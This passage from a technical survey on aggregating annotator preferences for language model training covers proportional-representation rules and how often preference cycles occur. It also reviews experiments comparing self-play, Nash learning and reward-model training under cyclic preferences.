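
### Proportional representation

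Kim and colleagues want a model to give each response a probability that reflects the share of annotators who rank it first, rather than concentrate on the winning response. They object that when there are only two responses, both Borda and the minimax winner can ignore nearly half the population.

They propose four axioms. Two are familiar from voting theory. Monotonicity means that moving a response up in someone's ranking never reduces its probability, and Pareto efficiency means respecting unanimous preferences. The other two are new:

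- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability must be at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction may depend on the population.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size, and can never make it certain unless the group is the whole population.

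Borda satisfies both familiar axioms, and the minimax winner satisfies only Pareto efficiency. Random dictatorship satisfies all four, but a developer can't compute it from pairwise shares, because those shares don't determine how many people rank each response first.

The pairwise shares do provide an upper limit. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every rival, so the share who rank it first cannot exceed y's lowest preference probability against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit u(y) and give each response the probability

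π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z).

In the cyclic example, the limits are 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.45 for C. The rule produces A 38% of the time, B 19% and C 43%, while the true first-choice shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. In general, each response's probability is at least 1/Σu(z) times its first-choice share. This factor is 95% here, but it is much lower when many responses are nearly tied. With ten responses and an even split on every pair, it falls to 20%. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using pairwise shares can guarantee a factor above 2/M for every population with M responses.

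Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet consistency, because responses other than the Condorcet winner can have many first-choice supporters. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that shifts probability towards responses with a high u(y), until the rule always picks the minimax (Simpson–Kramer) winner.

In a test of this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, Borda's choice beat a randomly drawn film 77.8% of the time and the minimax winner 77.1%, but both gave zero probability to some films that people had ranked first. The proportional rule won only 59.9% of the time but gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share. A small language model trained on simulated preferences among ten colours beat the original model 62% of the time with the proportional rule and 86% with DPO. Even the proportional version gave some colours only 9% of their proportional share.

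In the Pell Grant example, the proportional rule would include the information 20% of the time and raise average utility by 0.64, compared with 3.2 for always including it. Most of the students who need the information still wouldn't see it. The rule would include it just as often if those students hardly cared about it, because the rule counts first choices and ignores how much people value them. Proportional representation is a standard of fairness between groups, so a developer who adopts it has to accept that it will sometimes reduce welfare.

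### What richer feedback would add

Asking each annotator for two comparisons on the same prompt can reveal information that one comparison doesn't. In the population where every pair split evenly, 10% of annotators valued A highly and the rest slightly preferred anything else. If each annotator compares one response with two different rivals and makes independent mistakes, A wins both comparisons 28% of the time, while any other response does so 25% of the time. A's rate is higher because the annotators who value it highly nearly always choose it twice.

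The lower bound of Gölz and colleagues covers every possible rule only when each annotator gives a single comparison. With two or more comparisons each, it still covers Borda and the minimax winner, because both use only pooled shares and ignore which answers came from the same person. Collecting more answers per annotator therefore helps only if the developer also records who gave each answer and uses a method that takes this into account.

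Halpern and colleagues report a stronger result by Chidambaram and colleagues for annotators whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and whose utilities depend linearly on known features of the responses. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the distribution of annotator types. The developer could then optimise average utility or a more egalitarian measure, such as Nash welfare, which is the product of utilities. A response with utility 2 for everyone has the same average utility as one with utility 3 for half the population and 1 for the rest, but it has higher Nash welfare.

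The survey also describes work by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showing that, under suitable assumptions, utilities are almost completely identifiable when annotators choose the best of three responses. If there are only three responses in total, these choices would also show how many people rank each one first, which random dictatorship requires. Response times may help too, because a quick answer can indicate a strong preference.

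Asking people to rate each response is more direct. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a score to reported utilities by least squares recovers the average utility of every response. This works only if the ratings are accurate and people use the scale in the same way. An annotator who gives every decent answer 10 out of 10 may value the answers no more than one who never goes above 7. Annotators can also exaggerate their ratings to gain more influence.

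## How often preferences cycle, and what changes in trained models

The rules for choosing a winner differ most when the best responses form a cycle, so which rule is used matters more if such cycles are common. Psychologists and voting theorists have looked for cycles for decades, mostly in choices unrelated to language models. More recently, researchers have trained models towards different targets and compared the results.

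### Cycles in one person's choices

The best-known experiment on individuals is Amos Tversky's from 1969. He offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. Each step along the set lowered the prize by 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00, and raised the chance of winning by 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24. Neighbouring gambles had almost the same chance of winning, so several students took the larger prize. But they took the better odds when choosing between the first gamble and the last, which completed a cycle. Tversky had selected his eight students from a group of 18 because they seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are.

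Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They pointed out that a person may have a consistent ranking at any moment but change it between trials. Someone who holds each of the three rankings in the textbook cycle a third of the time will choose A over B in two thirds of trials, and likewise B over C and C over A, without ever having a cyclic preference. They therefore tested whether a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices. For three options, this is the earlier check that the probabilities around a cycle sum to at most 2. Many of the datasets passed, including some from experiments designed to produce cycles. Michael Birnbaum objected that the test treats a person's repeated choices as independent, which they may not be.

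Swamy and colleagues write that the assumption that individuals have consistent preferences contradicts psychological findings about human decisions. They cite Tversky and a 1970 column by Martin Gardner, which was about dice. The claim looks too strong after the reanalysis.

In a 1954 experiment, Kenneth May found preference cycles in individuals and in the group. He asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Majorities preferred x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29. The three majority shares sum to 2.08, above the maximum of 2 for consistent rankings, so at least some students were not ranking consistently. Individually, 17 students had the same cycle as the group. Without them, y would beat x by 23 to 22 and z by 40 to 5, so the group would have no cycle.

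### Cycles in elections

Ad van Deemen's 2014 survey, *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. This probably overestimates the rate for elections in general, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle.

Cycles also seem to be rarer in larger groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online service for ranked polls, reported in 2024 that about 17% of polls with at least ten voters had no Condorcet winner. The figure was about 2% for polls with at least 100 voters and 1% for those with at least 300.

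In 1948, Duncan Black gave a reason why cycles might be rare. If the options lie along a single line, such as from left to right in politics, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences cannot cycle. Preferences about how long an answer should be may have this shape. But annotators who weigh length against accuracy and tone are judging on several dimensions, so cycles are possible.

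Elections are an imperfect guide to language models because they usually have only a few candidates, while a prompt has practically unlimited possible responses.

### The near-certainty theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

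where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Each annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently of the other annotators. In one version of the theorem, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, rankings come from the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. All the weights lie between two fixed limits.

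Cycles become so likely because, when the responses are divided into separate groups of three, each group is a new chance for a cycle. Under both versions, an annotator's order within one group is independent of their order within another. With three annotators and equally likely rankings, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. The probability that at least one group cycles is therefore 1 − (17/18)^(n/3) for n responses, which is 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. The true probability of a cycle is higher because cycles can also span several groups.

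However, these cycles occur in a small panel, and the population it is drawn from has none. Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks response y above z with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(z)), where λ(y) is the weight of y. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score, so a reward model can exactly fit the preferences of an unlimited population of such annotators. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, but with 101 annotators the probability is below one in a million.

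The theorem keeps the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. Because the weights are bounded, more and more responses have nearly equal weights, and a small panel's majority preferences will eventually form a cycle among some of them. This is a good reason not to trust the majorities of a small panel. It does not show that a reward model must misrepresent the wider population, although Liu and colleagues' conclusion about "human preferences" might suggest that it does. Real annotators could produce more cycles than the Luce model predicts if they fall into groups with opposed rankings, or fewer if they mostly agree.

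A cycle among poor responses also matters little. Liu and colleagues show that, when no pair is tied, the responses divide into ordered tiers, and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. Each tier contains either a single response or a cycle. The minimax winner includes only responses from the top tier.

Their second result does concern the top tier. With m annotators and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three annotators this is n^(−1/2), so 100 times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. The probability still goes to zero if a minority of the annotators have arbitrary rankings. But the theorem's explicit upper bound is very loose. Even with three annotators and equal weights, it stays above 1 until there are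 about 10³⁰ responses. The paper's simulations match the predicted rate with far fewer responses.

Liu and colleagues also estimate that a cycle occurs in about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses. This estimate treats every division as equally likely, and nothing suggests that this is true of real populations.

### Ruling out false cycles

Sampling noise can create a cycle even when a Bradley–Terry model describes everyone's preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 84% of the time. If one annotator labels each pair, the labels form a cycle 15% of the time. This rises to 25% if annotators are evenly split on all three pairs.

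Under Bradley–Terry, false cycles are equally likely in both directions. In the cyclic example, one label per pair gives "A over B, B over C, C over A" 26% of the time and the reverse only 4% of the time. A clear excess in one direction is evidence against Bradley–Terry, but it doesn't prove that the majorities cycle, because the acyclic example also has one, with figures of 24% and 1%.

More labels per pair reduce the noise, but slowly when a majority is small. In the earlier variation on the cyclic example, C beats B by 51 to 49 and there is no cycle, but with 100 independent comparisons per pair, the observed majorities still form one about 37% of the time. In the cyclic example, where B beats C by 55 to 45, they form a cycle about 80% of the time with the same number of comparisons. Observing a cycle therefore only about doubles the odds that the labels came from the cyclic population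 rather than the other one.

A simple way to confirm that a cycle isn't due to chance is to test each of its three pairs separately and report a cycle only if all three majorities are statistically significant. Because all three must pass, testing each pair at the 5% level requires no correction for multiple tests. The number of comparisons needed depends largely on the smallest majority. A 55 to 45 majority takes about 620 comparisons to detect with 80% probability.

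A developer who searches many triples for a cycle needs to correct for multiple comparisons, since even ten responses contain 120 triples. Alternatively, the developer can look for suspected cycles in half the data and test them on the other half.

### Language-model data and model judges

Most human preference datasets for language models have only one label for most pairs, so they can't be used for this test. At 620 comparisons per pair, testing six responses to one prompt would take about 9,300 judgments across 15 pairs. Swamy and colleagues point to high rates of annotator disagreement in two fine-tuning datasets, but disagreement doesn't imply a cycle. If 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter response and 40% the longer one, annotators will often disagree on every pair, but the majority preference still ranks the responses from shortest to longest.

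Model judges are much cheaper to test, since a language model can compare thousands of pairs. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yi Xu, Laura Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares each system's answers with those of a baseline system. They found that the judges' preferences were not transitive, so the ranking of systems depended on the baseline. When they compared every system with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. A Bradley–Terry fit gives a Borda ranking when every pair is compared equally often, so their remedy for an intransitive judge was to use Borda with a broader pool of opponents.

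An evaluation by Munos and colleagues, which used Google's PaLM 2 Large to compare summaries from 14 models, also contains a cycle. PaLM 2 preferred a standard RLHF model to a self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model to a third model 51.2% of the time, and the third model to the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. Confirming majorities this small would take about 10,000 comparisons per pair, so the cycle could easily be noise. Even a real cycle wouldn't show that PaLM 2's preferences are intransitive on any one prompt. They could be transitive on every prompt and still cycle on average, just as voters with transitive preferences can produce a cyclic majority.

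Cycles in a model judge's preferences are poor evidence about human preferences. They still matter to a developer who trains on the judge's preferences, because the training target depends on them.

### How often the rules choose different winners

Zoghi and colleagues measured how often the rules agree in data from web search. They took 136 simple ways of ranking documents, such as by PageRank, from a Microsoft dataset. For each pair, they mixed the two lists of results 400,000 times and recorded which list attracted more clicks. They then drew thousands of random subsets of the 136 rankers and found each rule's winners in every subset:

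| Rules compared | Subsets in which their winners overlap |
|---|---|
| Minimax and Copeland | 99.94% |
| Minimax and Borda | 77.66% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

The minimax winner can be a mixture, so Zoghi and colleagues counted an overlap if the other rule's winner had any probability in that mixture. The 99.94% therefore doesn't mean that a minimax policy would nearly always choose the Copeland winner. But in 22% of the subsets, the Borda winner had no probability in the mixture.

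The table also implies that at least 26% of the subsets had no Condorcet winner. When a subset has a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner and the only minimax winner, so both rules overlap with Borda in the same cases. Their overlaps with Borda differ by 26 percentage points, and that difference can only come from subsets with no Condorcet winner.

With so many comparisons per pair, the standard error of each preference probability is below 0.1 percentage points, so few of these cycles are likely to be false. But the clicks were simulated by a program that imitated users who read widely on a topic and keep going after they find a good document. Under two other standard models of user behaviour, the full set of rankers had a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues also found that a Condorcet winner became less likely as they drew larger subsets. Some decline was inevitable, because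 two rankers always have a winner and the full set of 136 had none under the first model. The figures show that the choice of rule can matter often in realistic data, but not how often it matters for responses to a prompt.

### Self-play with a built-in cycle

Swamy and colleagues tested whether training reaches the minimax winner when preferences cycle. In their simplest test, three simulated groups of raters each had a consistent but different ranking of three options, and their pooled preferences formed a cycle. Self-play came very close to the exact minimax winner across a range of group sizes. Training with a reward model typically produced a policy that always chose one option.

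They also trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with preferences that depended on where it finished. A position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the position further from the centre won. At any one time the agent favoured a particular part of a circle, but that part moved around the circle during training, so the agent's average behaviour resembled the expected minimax winner.

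The comparison with reward models was well controlled because the two methods differed only in how they estimated the reward. Both could request new preference comparisons throughout training, and they used the same policy-learning algorithm and networks of the same size. A reward model refitted to fresh samples can in principle reach the minimax winner too, but the one in this experiment learned partly from stored older behaviour, which may be one reason it didn't.

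Their other experiments show how self-play and reward-model training can perform differently even without cycles. When a known reward determined every preference, both methods had the same target, yet self-play matched or outperformed the reward model. When the experimenters randomly flipped some preferences, self-play was about as good in some environments and noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages out errors across many comparisons. In a third test, the agent had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward low in the last quarter of an episode. Self-play did better there too, but the reward model scored each moment separately, so it could not represent a rule about the whole episode. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently worsened its results, which suggests that fresh comparisons mattered. None of these experiments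 used a language model.

### Nash learning on summaries

Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They started all the models from the same fine-tuned model and varied the opponent that each faced in training. The opponent could be the current model, the starting model or a blend of the two. PaLM 2 Large then compared the summaries:

| Training method | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against RLHF model |
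|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Blend, 12.5% starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend, 25% starting model | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Blend, 37.5% starting model | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Blend, 50% starting model | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Blend, 75% starting model | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Starting model only | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The best blend beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, but plain self-play narrowly lost to it. Results for similar blends differ by several points with no clear pattern, so part of the best result may be luck.

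Apart from the KL penalty, training only against the starting model corresponds to Borda with the starting model's responses as the pool. This was the only method in the table trained purely to beat the starting model, yet it had the lowest win rate against that model, as judged by PaLM 2. Its poor results are therefore probably due to the training, or to differences between the judge and the preference model, rather than to Borda as a target. The model may have soon won nearly every comparison in training, so that further improvement brought little extra reward while the KL penalty continued to hold it back, whereas a stronger opponent leaves more room to improve.

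The methods that used a preference model shared the same settings. RLHF used a reward model instead, and either of the two learned models could have been more accurate. Munos and colleagues say this makes a fair comparison difficult, and they don't claim that one approach is superior. They didn't tune the methods individually, and they suggest this could explain why some of their results differ from those of Daniele Calandriello and colleagues, who tuned each one.

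### Preference models that can represent cycles

The preference models used in Nash learning take two responses together as input, so the number of pairs to process grows with the square of the number of responses. The General Preference Model (GPM) processes each response once and represents it as a vector. In the two-dimensional version, each response is a point on a circle and beats those up to half a turn ahead of it, so three points spread around the circle form a cycle. This version can't represent a Condorcet winner above a cycle, because the winner would need every point in the cycle to lie within the half-turn ahead of it, and points that close together can't form a cycle.

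Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, address this by adding an ordinary reward to the cyclic part. They model the log-odds of preferring y to z as

r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z),

where c(y, z) = −c(z, y) comes from the two vectors. In the cyclic example, scores of 0.33 for A, 0.07 for C and −0.40 for B, plus a cyclic advantage of 0.66 for A over B, B over C and C over A, reproduce all three preference probabilities. A dominant response only needs a high enough reward to overcome the cyclic part.

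To test the design, Huang and colleagues built preference data from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt and ratings on several criteria. They arranged three responses in a cycle and made the fourth beat them all. The hybrid model learned this structure faster and more accurately than a four-dimensional GPM. A two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle. The researchers constructed the cycles themselves, so the result shows what the model can represent but doesn't measure how often people's preferences cycle.

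The gains were small on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick out good responses. With a small base model, the hybrid model scored 57.6% and the best alternative scored 56.4%. With a larger base model, the scores were 71.0% and 70.1%. Huang and colleagues highlight the "Ties" category, where prompts have several equally good answers. Scores in that category move in steps of 0.98 points, as they would with 102 prompts, so the hybrid model's lead there is one prompt for each base model. With the larger base model and a higher-dimensional cyclic part, removing some of the design's components raised the score by up to 0.6 points, so gains of about one point could partly reflect chance.

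The cyclic part may also help in ways unrelated to cycles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may capture some of the ranking. It contains no ranking information only if the vectors average to zero, and in a model they checked, the average was about (0.13, −0.51).

They next trained language models by self-play, changing only the preference model. The hybrid model generally gave better results than Bradley–Terry or GPM. Results improved further when training gave more weight to the ranking part and less to the cyclic part, multiplying them by 1 + 1/√t and 1 − 1/√t respectively in round t. Under this schedule, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its full weight in the third, when the ranking part still has 158%.

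In a test with a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, self-play with a Bradley–Terry preference model raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 38.4% to 48.8%. With the hybrid model and the new schedule, it reached 52.2%. About three quarters of the total gain therefore didn't require a preference model that can represent cycles. The remaining 3.4 points can't be attributed to representing cycles alone, because the schedule changed too. GPT models judged all the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues checked how well these judgments agreed with people's, but the gains may still partly reflect the judges' biases.

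### Separating the target from the training

Generating new responses during training can improve results under any target. Yunhao Tang and colleagues reported in 2024 that methods that do this clearly outperformed methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and that differences in the coverage or quality of the data didn't convincingly explain the gap. A comparison between self-play and RLHF on old data therefore changes both the target and the source of the responses. Self-play also has to generate and compare several responses per prompt, so a fair test would give both methods the same amount of compute.

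Even with these controls, a head-to-head win rate is a poor measure of the minimax winner's advantage. In the cyclic example, a perfectly trained minimax model would beat a model that always produces A, the Borda winner, half the time. The minimax model can win more than half the time only on prompts where the Borda winner lies outside its mixture, as in the acyclic example, where it would win 55% of the time. For the target alone to explain a result such as 59.8% across a whole dataset, the Borda winner would have to lose by about 60 to 40 on nearly every prompt, or by much more on fewer prompts. Differences in optimisation or in the learned preferences are a more likely explanation.

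A better experiment would use prompts with confirmed cycles and train a model with each method on the same newly collected human comparisons. The researchers would then train a separate opponent to beat each model and ask new annotators to compare the responses. In the cyclic example, the best opponent would beat the Borda-trained model 60% of the time and the minimax-trained model 50% of the time.
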